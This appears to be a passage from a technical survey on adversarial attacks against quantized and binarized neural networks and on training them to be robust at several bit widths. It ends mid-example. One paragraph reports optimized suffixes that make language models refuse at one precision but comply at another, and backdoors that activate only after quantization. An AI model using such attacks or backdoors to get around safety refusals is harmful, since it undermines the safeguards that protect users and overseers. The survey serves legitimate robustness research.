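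To see which effect wins, they took 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions and compared the activations after the first layer of a Wide ResNet, a broader variant of the ResNet design. Their measure was

D = ‖A − A_adv‖ / ‖A‖,

where A holds the activations for the clean image and A_adv those for the altered one. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance for small budgets and increased it once ε exceeded 3 on the 0 to 255 scale.

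Disturbances are larger in deeper layers because each layer can amplify the disturbance it receives. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers that each stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.5 could together enlarge a disturbance about 58 times. A disturbance that is small enough for rounding to erase in the first layer may therefore grow large enough by the tenth for rounding to magnify it.

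Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. At ε = 8, the Wide ResNet's accuracy was 39.3% at full precision, 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 8.5% with 2-bit activations. They then trained networks with a penalty that keeps the factor by which each layer stretches a disturbance close to 1. With the strongest penalty, accuracy under attack was 49.1% at full precision and between 49.8% and 51.8% at 1 to 5 bits. Rounding no longer reduced accuracy once the layers stopped amplifying the disturbance, which supports the explanation. However, a single-step attack is too weak to show how robust these networks are.

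Bernhard and colleagues call the erasing effect quantization shift and attribute part of the poor transfer they measured to it. The effect would also explain why the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifiers fell in steps under transferred PGD attacks.

### What the angle between two gradients predicts

Bernhard and colleagues also suspected that gradients point in different directions at different precisions. They compared directions with the cosine similarity

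cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the gradients of the loss with respect to the same input at two precisions.

If the network is nearly linear around the image, moving the image a distance r along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by about r · ‖b‖ · cos(a, b), where a is the source's gradient and b is the target's. Moving it the same distance along b raises the loss by r · ‖b‖. An attacker who uses the source's gradient therefore has to move the image 1/cos(a, b) times as far to raise the loss by the same amount. The full-precision and 8-bit versions of EEGNet have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the extra distance is 0.2%. With a similarity of 0.1, the attacker must move the image ten times as far.

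Even a high cosine similarity between gradients doesn't guarantee that an attack transfers, because it doesn't measure where the boundary lies. In the three-input example, the gradients of the score are the weights, and their similarity is 0.988, but the attack at ε = 0.20 fails after rounding. Costa and Pinto's coffee classifiers also had almost parallel gradients, yet DeepFool's examples lost much of their effect at 8 bits. For attacks that use only the sign of each gradient entry, such as PGD, the signs of the large entries also matter more than the exact angle.

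Attacks can also transfer when the similarity is low. Bernhard and colleagues found values near 0 between their separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their Carlini-Wagner attack, with κ = 0, needed changes with an average length of about 0.6 to fool the networks at 2 to 4 bits, and their basic iterative method made changes of 1.17 on the full-precision network. By the linear rule, the iterative examples would need a similarity of about 0.5 to transfer, but most of them transferred anyway. This is probably because a gradient gives the slope at a single point, while an attack with 100 steps recomputes its direction at each step and can end where the networks make the same mistake. Still, the networks with 1-bit weights and activations had both the lowest similarities and the worst transfer.

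### When the gradient fails and the boundary has not moved

An evaluator can tell gradient masking from a boundary that really lies further away by trying other attacks within the same budget. A single success proves that an adversarial example exists within that budget.

Bernhard and colleagues ran such a comparison by attacking each CIFAR-10 network directly. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

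| Bit width | ZOO, only weights rounded | ZOO, weights and activations rounded | Carlini-Wagner, weights and activations rounded | SPSA, weights and activations rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 0% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 73% | 5% | 0% |

Judged by ZOO alone, rounding the activations to 2 bits looks like an excellent defence. But SPSA, limited to ε = 0.03, fooled the same network on every image. ZOO estimates the slope for one input value at a time as

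( g(x + h·e_i) − g(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h,

where g is the quantity the attack wants to change, h is a small constant and e_i picks out the i-th input value. The estimate is zero when rounding hides the shift, and enormous when the shift moves an activation to another grid value and the output jumps. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids both problems by using the straight-through estimator, and SPSA copes better because its way of estimating slopes suits noisy functions. Rounding only the weights causes no such trouble, because the activations still respond smoothly to the input.

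Costa and Pinto estimated gradients in a similar way and counted the entries that were exactly zero. These made up 70.20% of entries at full precision, 72.68% at 16 bits and 88.18% at 8 bits. Most of the zeros were therefore present before any rounding, and 8-bit rounding added about 18 percentage points.

### Binarized networks

Gradient masking is easiest to see in binarized networks. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) defines these as networks whose weights are all −1 or +1 and whose activations keep only the sign of their input. Some researchers use the name for networks that binarize only the weights.

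The claim that binary networks resist attack goes back to *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* by Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017). They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The largest binary network kept 78% accuracy, while the full-precision network of the same size kept 17%. They also trained a binary version with a small learned constant that scales the hidden-layer activations. Scaling raised its clean accuracy to that of the full-precision network, but its accuracy under attack was only 16%.

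A scaling constant would be unlikely to destroy real robustness, so the unscaled network may have seemed robust only because its gradients were masked. Galloway and colleagues themselves compared the unscaled result to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that turned out to mask gradients. But the scaled network was trained separately, so its decision boundary may also have differed.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, removed this doubt by leaving the trained network alone and rescaling the logits only inside the attack. The usual loss first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and its gradient with respect to the input is

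∇ₓL = −β · (y − p(β)) · J.

Here J describes how each logit changes with each input value, y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, β is a positive number that multiplies all the logits, and p(β) lists the resulting probabilities. An ordinary attack has β = 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is larger by 120. The wrong class then has a probability of about e^(−120), which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit floating point can hold. It is stored as 0, so y − p becomes exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by β = 0.05 reduces the gap to 6 and gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.25%, which is enough for a usable gradient. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's classifications and decision boundary do not change.

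The choice of β is a compromise, because the gradient also vanishes as β approaches 0. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two rules. One sets β so that the average stretching from input to logits is 1, then ensures that the true class's probability stays far enough from 1. The other finds the β at which a small change in the image changes the gradient most. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The last column uses the better of the two rules.

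| Network | What is binary | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | nothing | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

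The fully binary VGG-16 appeared to withstand PGD on 78% of images, but almost all of that robustness came from the failed gradient. An attack whose loss uses ratios of logit differences, and so doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.00%. AutoAttack includes an attack with this loss, so it is less likely than plain PGD to miss this kind of masking.

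Gupta and Ajanthan had already found the failure with a transfer test. They ran PGD on a full-precision network with the same design and training data, then tested the examples on the binary network. These examples did more damage than PGD computed on the binary network itself, a sign of masking also seen in Costa and Pinto's 8-bit networks. Adding steps to the direct attack didn't make it stronger, which also points to masking. Varying the budget showed nothing unusual, so this check alone would not have revealed the failure.

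These results seem to conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, who saw no masking when only the weights were binary. The basic iterative method left both that network and the full-precision one with 7% accuracy. The outer layers probably explain the difference. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, and the logits of their weight-only networks varied about as much as those of the full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer. When they tested ImageNet networks with full-precision outer layers and scaling constants in between, ordinary PGD succeeded completely. The masking is therefore more likely to come from badly scaled logits than from the binary weights themselves.

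Binary networks can still gain real robustness from adversarial training. After such training, ResNet-18s with binary weights kept 39% to 42% accuracy under the rescaled attack, compared with 47% for the full-precision network. Rescaling the attack lowered the binary networks' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so masking explains little of the accuracy they kept.

Khalil and colleagues avoided gradients by treating the attack as a combinatorial search. Bernhard and colleagues note that the search worked well on MNIST but requires too much computation for large networks.

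### Do quantized networks need larger distortions?

Another way to measure robustness is to record how much an attack must change an image to succeed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, did this at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits and concluded that quantization offers some resistance, because attacks on quantized networks need larger distortions. The study tested a small MNIST network and ResNet20, a compact CIFAR-10 classifier. Weights and activations had the same bit width, except in the first and last layers, which stayed at full precision. Each of five attacks ran on 1,000 correctly classified images, and the results are averages over three runs. The table shows results for three of the attacks on ResNet20, with distance measured as the overall length of the change.

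| Bit width | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Carlini-Wagner distance | Boundary Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 11.9% | 0.111 | 2.387 |
| 16 | 36.7% | 0.112 | 2.803 |
| 12 | 30.8% | 0.102 | 3.128 |
| 8 | 29.9% | 0.155 | 2.904 |
| 4 | 29.2% | 0.249 | 2.859 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 0.360 | 2.603 |
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.822 | 2.816 |

The Carlini-Wagner column supports the conclusion. The attack succeeded on nearly every image, and it needed a change more than seven times as large at 1 bit as at full precision. The other columns don't show the same trend. Among the quantized networks, resistance to FGSM was highest at 16 bits and lowest at 1 bit, the reverse of what we would expect if coarser rounding protected the network. The Boundary Attack distances show no consistent trend with bit width, and on MNIST they were shorter at 2 to 16 bits than at full precision.

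Any successful adversarial example sets an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but a poor attack can set that limit far too high. At 16 bits, the Carlini-Wagner attack found examples 25 times closer than the Boundary Attack did, so the Boundary Attack's distances are poor estimates of the distance to the boundary. The Boundary Attack ran for only 12 rounds on ResNet20. On the 1-bit ResNet20, about 280 of its 3,000 images were unrecognizable, and the study left such images out of its averages. Those failures suggest that the search got stuck, although the study interprets them as a form of resilience.

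The Carlini-Wagner figures may also be too high. The attack took only 25 gradient steps at a time, and the study reports that it converged more slowly at low bit widths. It also used κ = 5, which requires a gap of 5 in each network's logits. A network with a smaller range of logits needs a larger change to reach that gap, even if its boundary is equally close. With κ = 0, Bernhard and colleagues found average distances of 0.58 at full precision, 0.55 to 0.60 at 2 to 4 bits, and 0.78 at 1 bit, so only the 1-bit network needed substantially more distortion than the full-precision one, by about a third.

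Transferred examples show that the decision boundaries of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit classifiers were much closer to the images than the Boundary Attack could find. On the 8-bit coffee classifier, the Boundary Attack's changes had an average length of 25.56, but AutoAttack's transferred examples, with an average length of only 2.87, still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of images. On CIFAR-10, the lengths at 8 bits were 1.38 and 0.17, and the transferred examples were nearly as effective. The Boundary Attack's larger changes at 8 bits are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

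The decision boundary is most plausibly truly further from the inputs at 1 bit, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needed more distortion in both studies. Even there, any extra distance gave almost no protection at the common budget of 8/255. Gupta and Ajanthan used PGD with rescaled logits to attack four designs with binary weights and activations, and none kept more than 0.23% accuracy.

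## Can an attacker aim at every precision at once, or at only one?

An attacker who has the weights and knows which precisions a device may use can search for an image that fools the network at all of them, or for one that fools it at a single precision and leaves the others correct. A transfer rate, by contrast, measures how often an attack computed at one precision also works at another when the attacker hasn't tried to make it work there.

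### One change for several precisions

An ordinary attack at precision s solves

max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_s(x + δ), y),

where f_s is the network run at s bits. If the device may use any bit width in a set Q, the attacker can instead maximize the average loss over the set:

max over |δ| ≤ ε of (1/|Q|) · Σ over q in Q of L(f_q(x + δ), y).

To aim at every precision at once, PGD only has to average the gradients of all the precisions before taking the sign. Suppose an image has four pixels and the slopes of the loss are (3, 1, −1, 2) at 8 bits and (1, −2, −1, −1) at 2 bits. The table shows how much one step of size α changes each loss if the slopes stay constant over the step.

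| Gradient used | Change in 8-bit loss | Change in 2-bit loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +7α | −α | +3α |
| 2-bit | +α | +5α | +3α |
| Average of both | +5α | +3α | +4α |

The step computed at 8 bits slightly lowers the 2-bit loss, so it would count as a failure in a transfer test. But another step raises both losses. Compared with the first step, it leaves the 8-bit loss only 2α lower and the 2-bit loss 4α higher.

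The joint attack needs one forward and one backward pass per precision at every step, so attacking four precisions takes four times as much computation as attacking one. The attacker can save time by sampling a single precision at each step, but this makes the attack direction noisier. If the device picks its precision at random, the attacker can also average the network's outputs across precisions instead of its losses.

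A high average loss doesn't guarantee that the image fools every precision, because the loss can keep growing at a precision where the network is already wrong. An attacker who needs all of them can maximize the smallest gap instead,

max over |δ| ≤ ε of min over q in Q of m_q(x + δ),

where m_q is the lead of the best wrong class over the true class at q bits. If this minimum is positive, the image fools the network at every precision in Q.

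### A substitute that runs at two precisions

Many attackers don't have their target's weights and don't know its bit width or architecture. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines this attacker's goal as finding one perturbation δ that maximizes the probability of misclassification averaged over bit widths and architectures. Since the attacker can't run the targets, they have to craft δ on a substitute model and rely on transfer.

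They first tested how much the substitute's bit width matters, using ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 on ImageNet at 32, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The attack resembled PGD but added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Its budget was 16/255. The table gives the share of images that fooled each target, averaged over the target's six bit widths.

| Substitute | ResNet-18 targets | ResNet-34 targets |
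|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 91.9% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-34, full precision | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 93.5% | 95.6% |

The 2-bit substitute did better on average in every case. When the architectures differed, it did worse only in attacks from ResNet-18 on the full-precision and 8-bit versions of ResNet-34, by one to three percentage points.

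Yang and colleagues read the losses within one architecture as agreeing with Bernhard and colleagues' finding of very poor transfer, but even for the worst pair, from full precision to 2 bits on ResNet-34, the attack still succeeded on 76.7% of images. Its budget was about twice that of Bernhard and colleagues. Transfer also did not decline steadily with bit width. Attacks made on the full-precision ResNet-34 transferred at 99.2% to the 8-bit version and 78.8% to the 5-bit version, and the rate then stayed between 76% and 80% down to 2 bits. A single drop like this may reflect how the networks were trained more than how coarsely they round.

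The quantization aware attack improves on the plain 2-bit substitute by training it for more than one precision. Its general objective is

min over w, β of Σ over q, Σ over i of L(f_q(x_i, w, β), y_i),

where w stands for the weights and β for the quantizer's settings, so that one set of weights has to classify the training images well at every bit width q. Training at all bit widths would be slow, and the statistics that batch normalization collects differ too much between 2-bit and 32-bit weights for one set to serve both. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the weights at 2 bits throughout and varied only the activations, which the network rounds after normalization. Starting from a trained 2-bit network, they trained it for one more pass through the data, rounding the activations to 2 bits on one batch and leaving them at full precision on the next. The attack alternates in the same way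 from step to step, so two successive steps together approximate a step on the average loss.

The table shows the average share of ImageNet images on which the attacks succeeded, using ResNet-34 as the substitute model. The stronger of the two base attacks combines momentum with several transformations of the image.

| Targets | Momentum attack | With the two-precision substitute | Stronger attack | With the two-precision substitute |
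|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ordinary full-precision networks | 58.2% | 79.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| 5 adversarially trained networks | 23.3% | 34.6% | 73.8% | 82.6% |
| 9 quantized networks, 2 to 8 bits | 81.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

The gains are smaller when the base attack is already good, and on the quantized networks it left little room for improvement. The improvement over plain PGD was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the average success rate against eleven quantized networks of 1 to 8 bits rose from 56.0% to 79.0% with a ResNet-20 substitute and from 42.5% to 81.4% with a ResNet-56.

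Part of the gain comes from mixing precisions during the attack. With one substitute's activations kept at full precision, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 59.0% of images. The rate was 64.7% with the activations kept at 2 bits and 75.2% when they alternated between the two. Alternating also worked better than attacking a 32-bit network and a separate 2-bit network together on every target except ResNet-50, where averaging the two networks' logits did slightly better.

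The reason for the gain is less certain. Yang and colleagues point to better aligned gradients, but the average cosine similarity to the targets rose only from 0.118 for the full-precision substitute to 0.125. By the linear rule, that shortens the distance the attacker needs by about 6%, too little to explain the jump from 58.2% to 79.1%. They also measured how sharply the loss falls when an adversarial image moves slightly. Images on a flat part of the loss should still fool a slightly different network, and the loss was much flatter for the 2-bit ResNet-34 than for the full-precision one (60.5 against 146.1 on their scale). The extra training lowered the figure only to 58.7, so flatness may explain why 2-bit substitutes transfer well, but not why adding the second precision improves transfer further.

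### Fooling only the quantized version

Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, pursued the opposite aim with an attack called DIVA. It looks for an image that the quantized network on a phone or camera gets wrong while the full-precision original on the company's server still gets it right. The attack runs PGD on

p_orig(y | x + δ) − c · p_quant(y | x + δ),

where the two terms are the probabilities that the original and the quantized network give to the true class. A larger c puts more weight on fooling the quantized network, and a smaller one on keeping the original correct. By default c is 1.

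The tests used 8-bit versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 and 3,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. Each attack ran for 20 steps at ε = 8/255 and counted as a success only if the quantized network misclassified the image and the original did not.

| Attack | Weights the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the quantized network | quantized | 30.2–50.9% |
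| DIVA | both | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA with a reconstructed original | quantized | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with both reconstructed | neither | 30.3–77.2% |

To reconstruct the original, they trained a full-precision network to imitate the outputs of the quantized one, using about 12,800 ImageNet images that they had not used to fine-tune the original. The extra aim only slightly reduced how often the attack made the quantized network fail, from 98.4 to 98.7% of images with PGD to 95.1 to 97.0% with DIVA.

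The two versions of ResNet50 had nearly the same clean accuracy, 72.1% and 70.1%, but on 8.1% of images one version was right and the other was wrong. Many of these errors cancelled out in the average. DIVA perturbs an image to cause such a disagreement. It tries to maximize how much the change in precision shifts the gap between the wrong class and the true one, while PGD does not control that shift. An 8-bit network can therefore match its original closely on ordinary images even when almost every one of those images has an input close to it on which the two networks disagree.

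This matters for testing because a company may ship thousands of adapted versions of a model and usually validates only the original, as Hao and colleagues explain. If an engineer takes a suspicious image from a phone and runs it through the original model on the server, the model classifies it correctly, so the fault doesn't appear. In a face recognition test with 150 people, the original had 99.4% accuracy and the 8-bit version 99.0%, yet the DIVA attack succeeded on 98% of images.

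Adversarial training made it much harder to fool the quantized network without also fooling the original. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD's success rate by the same measure fell to 10.5% and DIVA's, with c = 5, to 12.8%, although another value of c did better. The quantized network was still wrong on about 78% of attacked images, so the original must have been wrong on most of those too. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region between the two decision boundaries. If so, it makes the precisions agree more, and ordinary attacks would transfer better between them.

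The same kind of search works on language models. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimized a suffix for each request to make a model refuse at one precision and comply at the other. This succeeded on average in 84.0% of cases between two 16-bit floating-point formats and in 99.5% between 16-bit and 8-bit integers. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) used a single suffix for all requests and found a modest effect, with the gap in harmful compliance between a 4-bit model and its 16-bit original widening from 8.22 to 13.62 percentage points. All of these attacks leave the weights unchanged, whereas *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) trained backdoors into a network's weights that take effect only after quantization.

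### A substitute learned from the device's answers

An attacker without access to the weights can still build a substitute by querying the device. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, assumed that the attacker can feed images to a microcontroller running an 8-bit network and see only the predicted class. They queried the device with 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a full-precision network on its predictions for ten epochs. The substitute agreed with the device on about 83% of predictions. The queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three commercial boards.

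They then computed PGD and FGSM examples on the substitute at ε = 8/255. PGD lowered the 8-bit classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers equally well to both versions, but they also write that it is less effective at full precision and so exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The table gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percentage points and shows how both statements arose. The figures for the other attacks come from Costa and Pinto, who ran them directly on each version.

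| Attack | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD through the substitute | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM through the substitute | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, limit on overall change | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Square Attack, limit on peak change | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 81.0 | 80.6 |

The attack through the substitute did about equally well on the full-precision and quantized versions, while ZOO and Square Attack did far better at full precision. The substitute attack is therefore weaker at full precision only relative to those two, and the comparison is loose because the budgets differed. The table gives no evidence of a weakness specific to quantized hardware. The substitute was a full-precision network, and it avoided the gradient masking that stopped ZOO. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of security on small devices, likewise describes a smooth full-precision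 substitute as an easy way around the vanishing gradients of a quantized network.

Costa and Pinto's finding of poor transfer to 8-bit networks conflicts little with the results of Huckelberry and colleagues, although the latter see a conflict. The poor transfer came mainly from attacks that stop near the boundary, and Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples transferred well. The two studies also measured different things. Huckelberry and colleagues trained substitutes on the answers of each version, so the similar losses show that both versions are about equally exposed, but not necessarily that the same image fools both.

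On the person detector, the attack lowered accuracy by only 10 to 13 percentage points at either precision. The more likely cause is a poor substitute model, which was right on only 70 to 72% of images, compared with 85.6% for the detector. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples, made on the detector's actual full-precision version with a tuned budget, worked far better against the 8-bit version. Huckelberry and colleagues instead think that a single boundary between two classes is harder to cross.

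### How little a low transfer rate rules out

If an ordinary attack produces an image that fools two precisions, a joint attack could use the same image, so the transfer rate is a lower limit on the joint attack's success rate. The upper limit is the share of images that have an adversarial example at the precision that is hardest to fool. In Hao and colleagues' results, the two limits are far apart. PGD aimed at the 8-bit ResNet50 fooled it on 98.7% of images, and on about 58% it also fooled the original model. An attack aimed at both could succeed on anywhere from 58% to nearly all of the images, and the transfer rate does not show where in that range it would fall.

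DIVA also leaves open whether an attacker can fool every precision at once. It shows that near most images there is an input that fools only the quantized version, but another input within the same budget may fool both. A white-box attacker can run the joint attack on a network with switchable bit widths by using the stored weights to compute the gradient at each width. None of these experiments tested that attack on such a network. Until someone does, low transfer rates between its bit widths are evidence about attackers who guess the wrong precision, but little evidence about attackers who know every width the network can use.

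## How is one network trained to be robust at several bit widths?

Random precision training is the main method for making one network robust at several bit widths. For each batch of images, the training algorithm picks a bit width at random, computes adversarial examples at that width and uses them to update the shared weights. The method adds adversarial training to an older technique for keeping a network accurate at several precisions. It is also meant to make attacks transfer poorly between precisions, an aim that can conflict with making every precision robust.

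### One set of weights for every width

Lowering the precision of a trained network works down to about 8 bits but quickly fails below that. Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained at full precision on ImageNet and dropped bits from its weights, with and without recalculating its normalization statistics on training images. They compared the results with dedicated networks, each trained for a single width, and with their any-precision network, trained at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 bits together.

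| Bit width | Bits dropped | Bits dropped, statistics recalculated | Dedicated network | Any-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 75.95% | 75.95% | 75.95% | 74.96% |
| 8 | 74.68% | 73.73% | 74.71% | 74.91% |
| 4 | 42.70% | 57.12% | 71.24% | 74.75% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.35% | 69.44% | 73.24% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 61.08% | 63.18% |

For each batch, Yu and colleagues run the network once at every width in the list Q, add up the losses and update the weights once. The objective is

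min over θ of E[ Σ over q in Q of L(f_q(x), y) ].

They also use knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Here the 8-bit version imitates the full-precision one, the 4-bit version imitates the 8-bit one, and so on down. They suspect that distillation explains most of the gain over dedicated networks at low widths, but without it the 2-bit ResNet-50 still reached 72.88%, which is 3.4 points above the dedicated network. Joint training may help by itself, although the joint and dedicated networks also had different training schedules. On SVHN, however, joint training lowered the 1-bit accuracy of an eight-layer network from 90.94% to 88.21%.

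Sharing weights can only work if the different bit widths update them in similar directions. Yu and colleagues compared the weight gradients for each pair of widths and found cosine similarities between 0.909 and 0.964, with the lowest between 1 bit and the others. This explains why training converges, but we can infer little from it about attacks, which follow the gradient with respect to the input.

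The choice of training widths matters too. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 at 4 and 8 bits kept over 93% accuracy at every width from 3 to 8 bits, but its accuracy fell to 72.78% at 2 bits and to 10%, the chance level, at 1 bit. With training at 1 and 8 bits instead, accuracy never fell below 89.57%. The training widths should therefore include the lowest width the device will use.

### Why each width has its own normalization

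Batch normalization shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that later layers receive numbers in a stable range. For an output y, it computes

BN(y) = γ · (y − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs, and γ and β are learned. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of them, which it uses once training is over.

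Rounding changes these statistics. If the inputs to the three example weights, 0.30, −0.62 and 0.90, vary independently, each with a mean and variance of 1, the weighted sum at 8 bits has a mean of 0.578 and a standard deviation of 1.13. Dropping the last six bits changes the weights to 0, −1 and 0.5, which lowers the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.12.

If both widths share one running average and occur equally often, the average mean settles near 0.04. At test time, the normalized outputs then centre on +0.48 at 8 bits and −0.48 at 2 bits, although both centred on 0 during training. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative values to zero, so if the outputs follow a bell curve, about 68% of them remain nonzero at 8 bits and 32% at 2 bits, instead of half at each width.

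*Switchable Precision Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a network that shares batch normalization statistics across bit widths trains properly but makes inaccurate predictions afterwards. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, such a network did not converge, possibly because their bit widths included 1 bit, where the outputs shift most. Both works adopted switchable batch normalization, which keeps a separate μ, σ, γ and β for each width. This adds little storage. In Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50, the shared parameters take up 102 MB and each set of normalization parameters takes up 0.4 MB.

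### Competition between high and low precision

Separate normalization doesn't remove all conflict between the widths. *Double Rounding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) traces the remaining conflict mainly to the quantizer's step s, which the networks learn along with the weights. The gradients for s differ in size between high and low bit widths, so some widths converge faster than others. Yu and colleagues' quantizer sets the step by a formula, so it avoids this particular conflict.

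To balance the widths, Huang and colleagues give the step at each width b its own learning rate,

λ_b = λ · (1 − (1/L) · Σ over i of min(|g_{i,b}|, 1)),

where λ is the base rate, L the number of layers and g_{i,b} the clipped gradient for the step in layer i. A width with large gradients thus gets a smaller learning rate. They also update the weights after each width's loss instead of adding the losses first. The adjusted rates raised the 2-bit accuracy of ResNet50 on ImageNet from 70.28% to 72.31%, and that of MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, from 45.00% to 50.43%.

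On larger networks, one set of 8-bit integers can now be used at several widths with little loss of accuracy. Without distillation, Huang and colleagues' ResNet18 reached 70.74% at 8 bits, 70.43% at 4 bits and 66.35% at 2 bits, compared with 69.76% for the full-precision network they started from. The competition between widths is clearer in MobileNetV2. Its 8-bit accuracy was 72.42% when they trained it for 8, 6 and 4 bits, but fell to 70.98% when they added 2 bits, and the 2-bit version was still 20 points below full precision.

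In a preliminary experiment, *WinQ* (2026) trained a language model with about a billion parameters jointly at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The joint model's accuracy was 1.6% lower than that of separate models for each width, but it took 75% less training. None of these methods uses adversarial examples in training.

### Random precision training step by step

Retraining an adversarially trained network on ordinary images at several bit widths, to make it switchable, would probably destroy its robustness. Li and colleagues' own robust network lost nearly all of its robustness after 4-bit retraining on ordinary images. They also traced conflicting results on quantized networks to whether, and at which stage, researchers had trained for robustness. The training that teaches a network to switch widths therefore has to include adversarial examples.

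*Double-Win Quant* (2021) presented random precision training for this purpose, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, set it out as an algorithm. It starts with an untrained network that has switchable batch normalization, and repeats these steps for every batch:

1. Draw a bit width q at random from the set Q, which by default runs from 4 to 16 bits.
2. Quantize the weights and activations to q bits and switch to the normalization for q.
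3. Set the alteration δ to zero or to a random start, and take seven PGD steps on the q-bit network.
4. Update the shared weights on the altered images, still at q bits: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f_q(x + δ), y), where η is the learning rate.

Within each training step, the attack and the weight update use the same bit width q. Each set of normalization statistics therefore describes the adversarial examples made at its own width, while the weights learn from examples made at all widths. Fu and colleagues also combined the method with adversarial training that needs less computation than PGD, including FGSM-RS, which takes a single gradient step from a random start. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) likewise draws a new bit width at each step when training against adversarial patches.

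Fu and colleagues' default set leaves out 2 and 3 bits, the widths at which competition is worst, so their results don't show whether one network can be robust at both 2 and 8 bits.

### Folding normalization into the scale and bias

Switchable normalization needs no extra circuits at inference. A quantized layer multiplies integers and adds the products, giving an integer sum n. It then multiplies n by a scale s, the product of the weight step and the activation step, and adds a bias b. Normalizing the result with the parameters for width q gives

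γ_q · (s·n + b − μ_q)/σ_q + β_q = (γ_q · s/σ_q) · n + [ γ_q · (b − μ_q)/σ_q + β_q ].

The right-hand side is again a scale times n plus a bias. The device can compute this scale and bias in advance for each width and store them in place of s and b. The integer weights stay the same, so all widths can share them. Folding the normalization into the weights instead would require a separate set of weights for each width.

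In the three-weight example with γ = 1, β = 0, b = 0 and unrounded inputs, the 8-bit version has a scale of 0.0069 and a bias of −0.512, and the truncated 2-bit version has a scale and bias that are both 0.447. If all inputs equal their mean of 1, the integer sums are 74 and −1, and both versions output 0, as they should for an average input. To switch to a lower precision, the network reads fewer bits of each weight and looks up another scale and bias.

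### Three ways to pair the attack with the training

Step 3 could use a different attack from the one that Fu and colleagues chose. Their matched objective attacks and trains at the same precision:

min over θ of E over q, x, y of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_q(x + δ), y) ].

A joint objective trains against one alteration computed for the average over all precisions:

min over θ of E over x, y of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of (1/|Q|) · Σ over q in Q of L(f_q(x + δ), y) ].

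A crossed objective makes the alteration at a precision s and trains at another precision t:

min over θ of E over s ≠ t, x, y of [ L(f_t(x + δ_s), y) ], where δ_s maximizes L(f_s(x + δ), y) over |δ| ≤ ε.

Suppose that an attacker can choose among three alterations of one image, and that they produce the following losses.

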